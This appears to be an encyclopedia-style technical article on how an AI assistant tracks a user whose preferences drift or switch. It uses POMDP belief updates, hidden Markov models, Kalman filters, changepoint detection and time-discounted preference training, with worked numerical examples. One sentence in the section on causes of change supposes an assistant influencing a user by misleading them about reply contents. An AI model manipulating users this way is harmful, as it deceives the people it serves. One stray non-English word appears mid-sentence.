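# Updating beliefs about a changing partner in human-AI interaction

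## The problem: acting on beliefs about a partner who can change

Updating beliefs about a changing partner is a problem in decision theory and artificial intelligence. An agent works with a partner over many turns, and its choices should depend on what the partner wants. The agent cannot see what the partner wants and has to infer it from what the partner does, while the partner's wants, knowledge and habits may be changing. Usually the agent is an AI assistant and the partner is a person, but the roles are reversed when a person relies on an assistant that its maker keeps revising. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) write in *Preference Change* that for most of decision theory's history, its theorists studied rational choice on the assumption that preferences are static.

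Suppose an assistant drafts a short and a long reply to every message, and the user picks which to read. A user who prefers short replies picks the short one 80% of the time, and a user who prefers long replies picks it 20% of the time. The preference can change between turns without the user announcing it. Before each pick, the assistant has to decide which reply to put on top, and it does well if it chooses the length the user currently prefers. One long pick from a user who has so far picked short is weak evidence of a change, since a user who still prefers short replies picks the long one about once every five turns. Four long picks in a row are strong evidence that something has changed, but they don't establish what.

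### The parts of the model

Researchers usually model such a problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent makes a sequence of choices but sees only signals of the state, not the state itself. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP by the parts below.

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
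|---|---|---|
| States $s$ | What is true now and matters for the decision | The user prefers short replies, or prefers long ones |
| Actions $a$ | What the agent can do | Put the short reply on top, or the long one |
| Transitions $T(s,a,s')$ | The probability that state $s$ becomes $s'$ after action $a$ | The preference flips with probability $h$ between picks and stays with probability $1-h$ |
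| Observations $O(s',a,o)$ | The probability of seeing $o$ once the state is $s'$ | A short pick has probability 0.8 under a preference for short, 0.2 under a preference for long |
| Rewards $R(s,a)$ | What the agent gains from action $a$ in state $s$ | 1 if the reply on top has the preferred length, 0 if not |

The hazard rate $h$ is the probability of a switch at a given step. The example makes two simplifying assumptions: that $h$ is the same in both directions, and that the order of the replies affects neither the user's preference nor the pick. A POMDP does not need the second assumption. Because $T$ and $O$ both take the action as an input, changing their probabilities is enough to model an assistant whose ordering nudges the pick or slowly changes the preference. The assistant in the example never observes its reward, so it has to infer from the picks how well it is doing.

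Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, map these parts onto assistive software in general, with the user's expertise, fatigue or goals as the hidden state. They note that some of these may also be hidden from the user. They also warn against having the assistant treat the user as part of the environment. If the user's way of choosing then changes, the environment no longer responds to the same action in the same way, and the usual solution methods lose their guarantees.

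The example avoids this difficulty by including the user's changing preference in the state. The user's behaviour changes over time, but the probability that a user who prefers short replies picks one stays at 80%, and the probability that the preference flips stays at $h$. If these probabilities also changed, they would have to be added to the state too, and each addition makes the problem harder to solve.

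### From one belief to the next

The agent cannot see the state, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states. In the example, the belief can be written as a single number $p$, the probability that the user now prefers short replies. The expected reward is $p$ for putting the short reply on top and $1-p$ for putting the long one on top.

Updating takes two steps. The agent first predicts how the state may have moved since it last looked. A user who prefers short replies now either did so before and stayed, or preferred long ones and flipped:

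$$\bar p = (1-h)\,p + h\,(1-p)$$

Then the agent reweights that prediction by the likelihood of what it saw. After a short pick,

$$p' = \frac{0.8\,\bar p}{0.8\,\bar p + 0.2\,(1-\bar p)}$$

and after a long pick the 0.8 and the 0.2 change places. For any number of states, Kaelbling and colleagues put both steps in one formula:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

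The sum is the prediction, the factor $O$ reweights it, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. When $h$ is below one half, prediction moves the belief towards even odds, because the user is more likely to have changed as more time passes. Reweighting moves the belief towards whichever preference makes the pick more probable. In the example, every pick shifts the odds by a factor of four.

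The prediction step can account for much of what an agent infers. Kaelbling and colleagues show this with a robot in a corridor of four cells, where one cell is the goal and the other three look identical. The robot starts with a probability of one third on each of the three lookalikes. It tries to move east twice, with each move succeeding nine times in ten, and sees no goal either time. It now gives 74% to the cell at the eastern end. Each observation only rules out the goal cell, so the robot needs its model of how it moves to distinguish the other three. An assistant's assumptions about how preferences change shape its beliefs in the same way, and can lead it to wrong ones.

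Alternatives that take less computation discard information the assistant needs. An assistant that reacts only to the latest pick is wrong about the user one turn in five, even when the user never changes. One that stores only its best guess cannot distinguish a guess held at 51% from one held at 99%, though a single long pick should overturn the first and barely lower its confidence in the second.

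If the model is right, however, the belief itself keeps everything useful from the history. The next state and the next observation depend only on the present state and the action, so the past can affect the future only through the present state. An agent that has the correct distribution over that state gains nothing from also knowing the history. If two users with quite different histories both leave the assistant at $p = 0.7$, it should take the same action with both. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic.

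Kaelbling and colleagues' result assumes a correct model of both the transitions and the observations, but a model of a person is seldom that good. Suppose a user who prefers short replies picks them 60% of the time, and the assistant assumes 80%. Its belief then shifts too far after each pick. The full list of picks would reveal the mistake, because the share of short replies would stay near 60%, but an assistant that keeps only $p$ has discarded the list.

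People also have memories, which can break the assumption that the next state depends only on the present one. A user might tire of short replies only after twenty of them. Gori and colleagues give the standard fix, which is to enlarge the state with past states or a variable that represents the person's memory until the assumption holds again. To find how far back the dependence reaches, they suggest testing statistically whether the state $k$ steps ago helps predict the next one once the present state is known. This is practical for something like page layout but awkward for a preference, because the test needs a record of past states and nobody can observe a preference.

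### Why observed behaviour changes

Suppose a user who has mostly picked short replies picks long ones for several days. At least five kinds of cause could explain the change.

- Noise: the user still prefers short replies and happened to pick long ones, as such a user does in a fifth of all turns.
- A changed situation: the user has always liked short replies on a phone and long ones at a desk, and has moved from the phone to the desk.
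- The partner's learning: the user took long replies for padding, opened one, and found in it the worked steps they had wanted all along.
- Drift or a switch in taste: the user has come to enjoy detail for its own sake, either gradually over months (drift) or from one day to the next (a switch).
- The agent's influence: the assistant kept putting the long reply on top, and the user grew accustomed to length.

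The designers' assumptions determine which of these explanations an assistant can consider. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) sorts methods for modelling another party by, among other things, whether they assume its choices are deterministic or random and its behaviour is fixed or changing. Most early methods assumed fixed behaviour to avoid the added work of tracking changes. An assistant built that way has to treat several days of long picks as noise. One that assumes deterministic choice cannot allow for slips, so it has to attribute every odd pick to a change in the circumstances or the user. Albrecht and Stone also ask whether the modeller knows which factors the other party's decisions depend on. In the phone and desk example, it may not. The two-state model has no variable for the device, so it will report a change of preference each time the user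 sits down at the desk.

In real tasks, the situation often changes people's choices without changing their preferences. *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents shop and book travel for simulated users, includes preferences that no available option can satisfy. For example, a simulated shopper who wants strawberry protein powder learns that there is none and settles for vanilla, but still ranks the flavours as before.

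The same benchmark includes a harder case, the triggered preference. A user looking for running shoes has never heard of carbon-fibre plates, the agent mentions a shoe that has one, and the user realises that they want it. The benchmark defines such a preference as formed during the conversation, which sounds like a new taste, but "realises" suggests that the user always wanted whatever the plate provides and has just learned that it exists. In the benchmark's mathematics, the user's preferences are a fixed set, and the simulated user holds this one from the start, with an instruction not to reveal it until the feature comes up. This is a reasonable way to build a test, but it doesn't settle whether a real user would be forming a new preference or discovering an existing one.

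Unlike the other entries, influence is defined by who caused the change, not by what changed. An assistant can influence a user's beliefs by teaching them something true about long replies or by misleading them about what short ones leave out. It can also influence the user's tastes.

### Two questions inside "learning or drift?"

Much of the confusion in this area comes from using one phrase for two separate questions. The first is why the assistant's estimate changed. If the assistant used to put $p$ at 0.5 and now puts it at 0.95, did it gather evidence about a user who stayed the same, or did the user change? The second question, which arises only if the user did change, is whether they learned something or their tastes became different.

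*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) focuses on the agent's estimate of the user's preferences. Its simulated users talk to an assistant over several sessions, and a plan written beforehand specifies when a preference changes, from what to what, and how openly the user signals it. The evaluators therefore know at every point whether the assistant is still unsure about a preference or had good grounds for a confident belief that a later change made obsolete. Outside a simulation, an assistant lacks this information, yet it should treat old evidence differently in the two cases. A choice the user made last month is as informative as one made today if the preference has stayed the same, but it no longer shows what the user wants if the preference changed last week.

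Whether a user's tastes changed or only their beliefs about the replies matters for predicting what they will pick next. In the earlier example, the user found worked steps in the long replies. If the assistant stops including those steps, a user who had learned what the long replies contained goes back to the short ones, while a user who had come to like length for its own sake keeps picking long ones. Their picks may have been identical until then. The two-state model can't distinguish these users, because both moved from the same first state to the same second one. To distinguish them, the hidden state needs at least two components, one for what the user likes in a reply and one for what the user believes the long replies contain.

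Published models often don't separate these components. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) gives each user a hidden preference state and calls any change in it "preference drift", whatever the cause. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models rewards that can change and uses a still broader variable, a "cognitive state" that includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how a person evaluates an outcome. This breadth does no harm for the paper's purpose, which is to ask whose evaluation should count, but an agent that has to forecast the person's next choice needs the components separately. Here, "learning" therefore always refers to something the partner does, "updating" to something the agent does, and "drift" only to changes in the partner's taste.

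### Assistance games

In an assistance game, an agent serves a person whose utility function it does not know, and both receive the reward that function assigns. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave the standard form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The game starts with a random draw of an initial world state and a parameter $\theta$ that determines the person's utility function. The person sees $\theta$, but the agent knows only the distribution it was drawn from. Both then act and observe each other's actions. With $\theta$ as the hidden part of the state, this is the problem described above, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to solving a POMDP. An optimal agent needs only the current state of the world and its belief about $\theta$. But $\theta$ is drawn only once, so $h$ is zero in the terms of the example.

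Assistance games rest on three principles, which Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) restate in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. All three could hold for a person whose preferences change. The assumption that preferences are fixed comes from the mathematics, and *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) begins by objecting that existing assistance games cannot represent preferences that evolve in conversation.

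The example has so far taken the 80% for granted, but in an assistance game it depends on the user's strategy. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes explicit that the agent's belief summarises its evidence only relative to a particular human policy, because that policy determines how likely each action is. A user who knows that the assistant is watching might pick the short reply every time for the first few turns to make the preference clear. An assistant that still treats each pick as 80 to 20 evidence will learn less from those picks than the user meant to convey.

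In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) partly relax the assumption that the person's utility is fixed. The person's preference can drift or switch between rounds, but the whole sequence is set before play begins, so the assistant's actions cannot influence it. They also prove that if preferences can respond to earlier rounds, there are fundamental limits on how well any assistant can do.

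With $h$ set to zero in the example, the updating rule never discounts an old pick, so the assistant is slow to adapt when people do change. If it starts undecided and spends a hundred turns with a user who prefers short replies, and the user's preference then reverses, it will need, on average, about another hundred turns before its belief returns to even odds.

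## Updating beliefs when the partner drifts or switches

Each short pick multiplies the odds that the user prefers short replies by four. An assistant that starts at even odds and treats the preference as fixed therefore reaches odds of $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576 to 1, after ten short picks. If the user then picks long three times, the odds fall by a factor of $4^3 = 64$, to 16,384 to 1, and the assistant is still almost certain that the user prefers short replies. But a user with that preference has only a 0.8% chance of picking long three times in a row, compared with 51% for a user who prefers long replies. The three picks are good evidence that the preference has changed, but the assistant's model doesn't allow it to change.

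Now give the assistant a hazard rate of 0.05 per turn. Before each pick it predicts

$$\bar p = 0.95\,p + 0.05\,(1-p) = 0.05 + 0.9\,p$$

and then reweights as before. The first short pick takes the belief from 0.50 to 0.80. The prediction step lowers that to 0.77, and the second short pick raises it to 0.93. After the fifth it is at 0.98, where it stays. When the first long pick comes, the prediction is 0.935, and the new belief is

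$$p' = \frac{0.2 \times 0.935}{0.2 \times 0.935 + 0.8 \times 0.065} \approx 0.78$$

The second long pick takes it to 0.43 and the third to 0.16. A lower hazard rate makes the same reversal slower.

| Hazard rate | After ten short picks | After one long pick | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999999 | 0.999996 | 0.99998 | 0.99994 |
| 0.01 | 0.997 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

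Confidence levels off because the chance of a switch between picks lowers it as much as the next short pick raises it. At a belief of 0.983, the odds are about 57 to 1. The prediction step lowers them to about 14 to 1, and the next short pick multiplies them by four, which brings them back to about 57 to 1. The prediction can never exceed 0.95, however long the run of short picks, because there is always a 5% chance that the user has switched since the last pick. This cap allows three long picks to overturn the belief. In practice, an agent would usually have to estimate the hazard rate too, which is a harder problem.

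### Switching among known types

The calculation above is the smallest case of a hidden Markov model. In such a model, a hidden state moves among a fixed list of possibilities, each of which makes some observations more likely than others. Here the hidden state is the partner's type, a full description of how a partner of that type behaves. The agent needs the list of types, the probability that each type takes each action, and the probability that each type changes to any other. It then predicts and reweights as before, with one probability for each type.

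A domain expert can write the list of partner types, or the agent can build it from experience with earlier partners. According to Albrecht and Stone, this approach is attractive because it is fast. If the list includes the partner's true type, or one close to it, they say the agent can often find it after a few actions.

The assistant's conclusion depends on which types of user it considers. Suppose the example also includes a third type, a user with no preference who picks each length half the time. The assistant starts with one third on each type and divides the 5% chance of a switch equally between the other two. After the same ten short and three long picks, it gives 54% to "prefers long", 27% to "no preference" and 19% to "prefers short". With only two types, it gave 84% to "prefers long". The figure is lower now because the third type offers another explanation for some of the picks.

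A hidden Markov model suits a partner who returns to old habits. For example, a student might want short replies in exam weeks and long ones during the rest of the term. When exams return, the assistant only has to recognise the exam-week type, because it already has a description of how the student behaves then.

### Gradual drift

A list of types is a poor fit for a user whose ideal reply length creeps from 150 words to 250 over a year. The standard tool for such a case is the Kalman filter. In the form given by Piray and Daw (2020), in *A simple model for learning in volatile environments*, the hidden quantity $x_t$ takes a small random step each turn, and the observation $o_t$ scatters around it:

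$$x_t = x_{t-1} + e_t,\quad e_t \sim \mathcal N(0, v), \qquad o_t \sim \mathcal N(x_t, \sigma^2)$$

Here $v$ is the volatility and $\sigma^2$ the stochasticity. The filter takes both as known and constant. Under these assumptions the agent's belief is always a bell curve, so the agent needs to keep only its mean $m$ and its variance $w$. Each observation changes them as follows:

$$k_t = \frac{w_{t-1} + v}{w_{t-1} + v + \sigma^2}, \qquad m_t = m_{t-1} + k_t\,(o_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad w_t = (1-k_t)(w_{t-1}+v)$$

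The gain $k_t$ is the learning rate, the fraction of the prediction error that the agent adds to its estimate. Its numerator is the agent's uncertainty about the partner just before the observation, which is the uncertainty left from the last turn plus any added because the partner may have changed since. The denominator is the numerator plus the observation noise. An agent that is unsure of the partner and trusts its observations therefore moves its estimate most of the way to each new observation.

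An agent that begins with a variance of 10, a volatility of 1 and a stochasticity of 4 has gains of 0.73, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.40 on its first four observations. The gain then settles. Setting $w_t = w_{t-1}$ and eliminating $w$ gives the steady state:

$$\frac{k^2}{1-k} = \frac{v}{\sigma^2}$$

The value at which the gain settles depends only on the ratio of volatility to stochasticity. With volatility 1 and stochasticity 4 it settles at 0.39, and with both at 1 it settles at 0.62. Zero volatility gives the fixed-partner model again, in which the gain keeps falling towards zero and each new observation counts for less than the one before.

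Suppose the assistant sees how long each draft is after the user trims it. The user's ideal length moves by about 10 words from one draft to the next, and the trimmed length scatters around that ideal by about 20 words. Expressed as variances in units of ten words, the volatility is 1 and the stochasticity is 4. If the assistant expects 200 words and the user trims the draft to 150, its estimate of the ideal length falls to about 180. If the scatter were only 10 words, the same edit would lower the estimate to about 169.

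The filter's gain does not depend on the size of the surprise, which is a weakness when a user's preference changes suddenly. If the user's ideal drops overnight from 200 words to 100, the assistant closes on average 39% of the remaining gap each turn and is still off by about 8 words after five turns. Most people would recognize the change sooner if they saw a user who had always wanted 200 words repeatedly edit replies to about 100. The filter can't infer such a change because its assumptions make a jump of 100 words in one turn practically impossible. It also assumes continuous observations, so Piray and Daw have to use an approximation for yes-or-no choices, such as picking one of two replies.

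### Tracking the time since the last change

A third approach assumes that the partner behaves in one steady way until a change-point, then switches to another. The new behavior could be anything; it doesn't have to come from a list of types or be a small step from the old behavior. In *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, Adams and MacKay (2007) have the agent keep a probability distribution over the run length, the number of observations since the last change. At each step, the run length either grows by one or drops to zero.

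The hazard rate may depend on how long the run has lasted. If $P_{\text{gap}}(g)$ is the probability that a run lasts exactly $g$ steps, the hazard at length $\tau$ is

$$H(\tau) = \frac{P_{\text{gap}}(\tau)}{\sum_{t \ge \tau} P_{\text{gap}}(t)}$$

It is constant when the chance of a change is the same at every step. It rises with $\tau$ for, say, a user who changes projects about once a month. With each observation, the agent does the following:

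1. For every possible run length, it works out how probable the new observation was, using only the data since that supposed change.
2. It multiplies the probability of each run length by that figure and by $1-H$, and moves the result up to the next run length.
3. It does the same with $H$ in place of $1-H$, adds the results over all run lengths, and assigns the total to a run length of zero.
4. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one, and adds the new observation to the record of each surviving run.

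The agent predicts the next observation by averaging the predictions made under each possible run length, weighted by that run length's probability. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) describes the recursion as essentially the one used for hidden Markov models, with the run length as the hidden state.

The assistant can apply the method to the 13 picks without the 80% and 20% figures. It instead treats every rate of short picks between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start of a run, and keeps the hazard at 0.05. After the ten short picks, it assigns a 79% probability to no change having occurred. After the three long ones, it assigns 52% to a change just before the first of them, 11% to a change one pick earlier, and 9% to no change at all. It then estimates a 32% chance that the next pick is short, compared with 73% for an assistant that started from the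 same assumptions but ruled out change.

Adams and MacKay's algorithm gets slower as the data accumulate, because every past moment is a possible change-point. They suggest discarding run lengths whose combined probability falls below a threshold such as one in ten thousand, which keeps the average work per step roughly proportional to the typical run length. They ran the method on measurements from a drilled well, stock market returns and the dates of coal-mining disasters. In the well data, the estimated run length dropped to zero about where the readings jumped. They chose the rate of change by hand for all three, and none of the data concern preferences.

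This method assumes that behaviour after a change is independent of behaviour before it, which is a drawback when earlier behaviour returns. When the student's exams come round again, the method starts from scratch, while the hidden Markov model matches the behaviour to a known type.

### Windows and discounting as substitutes

Many systems use simpler methods. A sliding window keeps the last $n$ observations and ignores the rest, which amounts to assuming that the partner has not changed within the window and that older observations are worthless. Exponential discounting multiplies the weight of each observation by a factor $\gamma$ every turn, so evidence loses value at a steady rate regardless of what the partner does. Albrecht and Stone describe a poker program that uses this method to give more weight to an opponent's recent actions.

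A Kalman filter with constant gain $k$ does exponential discounting with $\gamma = 1-k$, since its estimate is an average of past observations with weights $k$, $k(1-k)$, $k(1-k)^2$ and so on, starting from the most recent. A designer who chooses $\gamma = 0.61$ has in effect assumed slow random drift with a quarter as much volatility as stochasticity. For a partner who changes in that way, discounting is as accurate as the full Kalman filter once the filter's gain has settled.

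When the partner switches suddenly, the setting matters a great deal. The table compares several rules on the same ten short and three long picks. The discounted versions shrink the log odds by the factor $\gamma$ before adding the evidence from each new pick.

| Rule | Belief in "prefers short" |
|---|---|
| Fixed preference | 0.9999 |
| Switching, hazard rate 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Window of ten picks | 0.996 |
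| Window of five picks | 0.20 |
| Discounting, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.94 |
| Discounting, $\gamma = 0.6$ | 0.12 |

The window of five gives nearly the same answer as the switching model here, but only because its length happens to suit this sequence. After a hundred steady picks, it would still use only the last five. The switching model instead treats strong agreement among recent picks as evidence of a stable preference, and gives old picks little weight once newer ones contradict them.

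### Tracking people's preferences

In *Inferring Non-Stationary Human Preferences for Human-Agent Teams*, Hughes, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that works with a person and maintains a belief about a hidden state, how much the person values each of several tasks or goals. The robot updates this belief after each short window of the person's behaviour, using inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the rewards that would make the observed actions sensible. The belief can follow gradual drift, and the robot marks a change of intent when two successive beliefs differ sharply. Hughes and colleagues report that in simulation the method tracked changing rewards and improved the team's performance. A short window lets the robot react quickly but may contain too few actions to distinguish one goal from another.

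Training a language model on people's judgements raises the same problem on a larger scale, because developers may collect those judgements over months or years. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, uses training examples that each contain a prompt and two responses, one of which a person preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. DPO gives old and new judgements equal weight, so if people have changed their minds, the old judgements act as wrong labels.

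Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add exponential discounting to DPO. If $h_\theta$ measures how much more the model favours the preferred response than it did before this training, the loss for a set of examples $i$, with judgements made at times $t_i$ and a present time $T$, is

$$\mathcal L(\theta) = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\big(h_\theta(i)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a judgement made 50 steps before the newest one has about 8% of its weight.

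In their analysis, discounting increases the trained model's error from limited, noisy data but reduces its error from change, so the choice of $\gamma$ has to balance the two. For a simplified class of models with $d$ parameters, they use $\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$, where $B_T$ is an upper limit on how far the true parameters move in total. The change can be gradual or sudden, but the developer has to know $B_T$.

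In a synthetic test, preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, rotated for 33 and stayed fixed again until step 100. The formula gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.94 for that path, but the method's accuracy stayed above 80% for any $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97. Sliding windows were more sensitive to the choice of length. A 33-step window, which covered only the final stable stretch, worked well. A 10-step window reached similar accuracy but trained more slowly, and longer windows did worse because they included judgements that contradicted the current ones.

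Son and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on data whose preferences changed over time. When survey opinions moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, the discounted method predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for the undiscounted methods. When the preferences switched abruptly, the gap reached 20 percentage points. It was widest when the switch came late and left few examples of the new preferences. Adding the date to each prompt made little difference. When the preferences in the data did not change, discounting did not hurt performance.

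These results show that discounting can remove the effect of stale labels, but the changes tested were artificial. The researchers simulated a population changing its mind by blending one country's answers into another's, or by switching from one automated judge to another. In one set of experiments, they also calculated $\gamma$ from the step at which the switch happened, which a developer would not normally know.

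*Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) builds a similar decay into preference training for multi-turn dialogues, where something the user said early on may contradict what they want now. It claims to be the first to use temporal decay in preference optimisation, although Son and colleagues had already discounted the loss on older data. *PREFER* (2026) studies a system that summarises reviews around what each user cares about and updates its estimate after every interaction. When a simulated user's interest moved from one aspect of the reviews to another, the system's estimates followed with a lag. A version that chose its material partly at random recovered better than one that did not, probably because a system that shows only what it predicts a user wants gets little feedback about anything else.

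### The costs of clinging and forgetting

An agent can keep an outdated belief or discard a valid one, and the two errors grow differently over time. Suppose the user's preference reverses after the ten short picks. The fixed model needs ten more long picks than short ones to return to even odds. This takes about 17 turns on average, and the model ranks the wrong reply first throughout. With a hazard rate of 0.05, two long picks in a row are enough, which takes about three turns.

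This speed causes mistakes with users who never change. They too sometimes pick the long reply twice in a row, and the assistant with the 0.05 hazard rate then ranks the wrong reply first for a turn or so. Over a long series, it does this on about 6% of turns, whereas the fixed model makes almost no mistakes with such users once it has seen enough picks.

Forgetting thus adds a small, steady number of mistakes, whereas the число of mistakes from holding on to old evidence depends on how much history the assistant has to overcome. In the earlier case of a reversal after a hundred turns, the switching model ranks the wrong reply first about fifteen times in two hundred turns, compared with about a hundred times for the fixed model. Without the reversal, the switching model still makes about eleven such mistakes, and the fixed model makes only a few at the start. In this example, some forgetting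 is worth the extra mistakes unless the designers are very sure that users don't change.

Developers can also look for signs of clinging in a model's prediction errors. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that if people's preferences change after a model's training data end, its error should grow the further ahead it predicts. The study trained models on individual participants' answers and tested them on later ones. For models trained on the second session, the increase in error fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.06$), so the result neither establishes nor rules out a change in preferences.

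The example counts every wrong turn as equally bad, but in practice some do more harm than others. Putting a long reply on top wastes a moment of the user's time, while forgetting that the user is allergic to nuts could do far more harm. It is a mistake to discount everything the assistant believes about the user by age at the same rate, because the assistant will then forget the allergy just because the user saw no reason to repeat it.

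In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) propose that an agent forget selectively. A user who switches from concise to detailed answers still wants them to be accurate, so the agent should relearn only the preferred length. The agent shows each user one of several possible responses and receives a rating for only that one. It tracks its uncertainty about each combination of features, which normally only shrinks as ratings come in. When a rating differs from the prediction by more than the recent average error for that user, the agent raises its uncertainty again, but only for the features of the response it just showed. It then tries responses with those features more often until its predictions improve.

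They tested it on data from 1,500 people who had rated responses from 21 language models, and added the preference changes artificially. Under moderate change, it scored 4 points higher than always choosing the apparent best response, and 3 to 10 points higher than windows and discounting. With stable preferences, it did about as well as always choosing the apparent best. However, the trigger is sensitive. Ordinary noise can also produce an error above the recent average, and the mechanism fires in about 40% of interactions. Large errors increase uncertainty much more than small ones, which limits the harm from false alarms.

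### When no model fits the partner

Every method above assumes something about how partners change, and real partners will violate those assumptions. Often this does little harm. Piray and Daw tested an extended filter, which also estimates volatility, on a hidden state that jumped between two values. The filter tracked the jumps well even though it assumes a random walk. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences (2020)* reports a similar result for inferring the goals of a person who is still learning how to reach them. In most cases, the agent only needed to model the person as learning, even if it had the wrong settings for how they learn. In both studies, the model got details wrong but allowed for the kind of change that took place.

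A wrong model structure is more serious. Suppose a user strictly alternates between picking short and long replies, perhaps because each quick question leads to one that needs detail. An assistant with the two-type model and a hazard rate of 0.05 will soon be wrong on every turn. After each short pick, it estimates a chance of about two thirds that the user now prefers short replies, so it puts the short reply on top, and the user picks the long one. The reverse happens after each long pick. Choosing at random would be right about half the time.

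Adding types can hide the problem. If the assistant considers all three types from the earlier example but does not allow for switching between them, each pair of picks, one short and one long, has a probability of 0.25 under "no preference" and 0.16 under either of the other types. After twenty such pairs, the assistant is more than 99.9% certain that the user has no preference, even though the user's next pick is perfectly predictable. Albrecht and Stone explain that this happens because Bayesian updating compares the models on the list with one another, not with the truth. All the probability can end up on a model that is almost arbitrarily wrong, as long as that model does not rule out what the agent has seen. Near certainty therefore does not show that the list of models is adequate.

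Changing behaviour is notoriously difficult to model because there is essentially no limit on what a partner may do in future. Existing methods restrict the problem to make it manageable. Some assume that the partner will eventually settle down or will switch among a few steady behaviours, and others give recent actions more weight. A more flexible option is to define each type of partner as a rule that takes the whole history as input. A type can then be "alternates" or "tires of short replies after twenty of them", though someone still has to think of each rule and add it.

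An agent can also test a model without comparing it to others, by checking whether the partner's behaviour is improbable under that model. Albrecht and Stone describe methods that compare the frequencies a model predicts with those in recent behaviour and reject the model if they differ too much. A frequency test would not reject the model of a user with no preference when the user is actually alternating, because the alternating user picks short exactly half the time, as a user with no preference would on average. A test of order would quickly reject that model, because it predicts that about half of the picks repeat the one before, and none of them do.

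After rejecting a model, an agent can try a different one or fall back on a cautious default. But the rejection does not show why the model failed or how to repair it, and Albrecht and Stone list this among the field's open problems. In the example, the assistant would know that the order of the picks matters, but not whether the user alternates out of habit or because of the questions. These two explanations give different predictions when two quick questions come in a row.

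## Telling real change from noisy behaviour

The rules in the previous section depend on how fast a partner changes (volatility) and how noisy the partner's behaviour is (stochasticity). An assistant with a new user knows neither. Suppose it expects the user to trim a draft to 200 words, and the user trims it to 150. If the user now prefers shorter drafts, the assistant should aim for about 150 words next time, but if the user was only in a hurry, it should stay near 200. Volatility and stochasticity both make such prediction errors larger, but higher volatility calls for a higher learning rate, while higher stochasticity calls for a lower one.

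### What the order of observations reveals

An agent can tell real change from noise because only real change lasts. Suppose a user who has been trimming drafts to about 200 words cuts one to 150. If their ideal length is still 200, they will probably trim the next draft to about 200, so the length will rise again. If their ideal has moved to 150, the next draft will end up near 150 too. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, describe this using autocorrelation, the degree to which each observation resembles the one before it. Volatility (real change) increases autocorrelation, and stochasticity (noise) reduces it.

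Under the Kalman filter's assumptions the separation can be exact. With $e_t$ for the random step, of variance $v$, and $n_t$ for the observation noise, of variance $s$ (earlier $\sigma^2$), the difference between successive observations is

$$d_t = o_t - o_{t-1} = e_t + n_t - n_{t-1}$$

and, because the steps and the noise are all independent of one another,

$$\operatorname{Var}(d_t) = v + 2s, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(d_t, d_{t+1}) = -s$$

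The covariance is negative because the same noise $n_t$ raises one difference and lowers the next. The real steps don't contribute to it, since each enters only one difference.

In the example of the trimmed drafts, measured in units of ten words, if the differences have a variance of 9 and a covariance of −4, then $s = 4$ and $v = 9 - 8 = 1$, and the Kalman filter's learning rate settles at 0.39. Another user's edits might also have a variance of 9 but a covariance of −1, which gives $s = 1$, $v = 7$ and a learning rate of 0.89. The variance is the same for both users, so only the order of the differences shows that the assistant should learn faster from the second user's edits.

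The spacing of observations also helps separate change from noise. The difference between two observations $g$ turns apart has variance $gv + 2s$. For the user with $v = 1$ and $s = 4$, this is 9 at one turn apart and 38 at thirty. Differences between edits made close together therefore mostly reflect the user's noise, while differences between edits far apart mostly reflect how much the user has changed.

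All this assumes that the noise is independent from turn to turn, but in people it often isn't. If a user works on a phone for a week and trims text heavily, the calculation would count this mostly as volatility because the trimming persists, even if the user's taste never changed.

### How much a short interaction can tell

The true variance and covariance settle the matter, but an agent has only estimates of them. If the steps and the noise follow bell curves, the standard error of the estimated covariance from $n$ differences is, for large $n$,

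$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d)^2 + 3\operatorname{Cov}(d)^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{81 + 48}{20}} \approx 2.5$$

for the user above and 20 differences. An estimate one standard error too close to zero would be about −1.5. With the variance still at 9, the assistant would infer $s = 1.5$ and $v = 6$, and set its learning rate at 0.83 when the right value is 0.39. An error of the same size in the other direction gives a covariance of −6.5 and a volatility of −4, which is impossible. The assistant would presumably round this up to zero and conclude that the user never changes.

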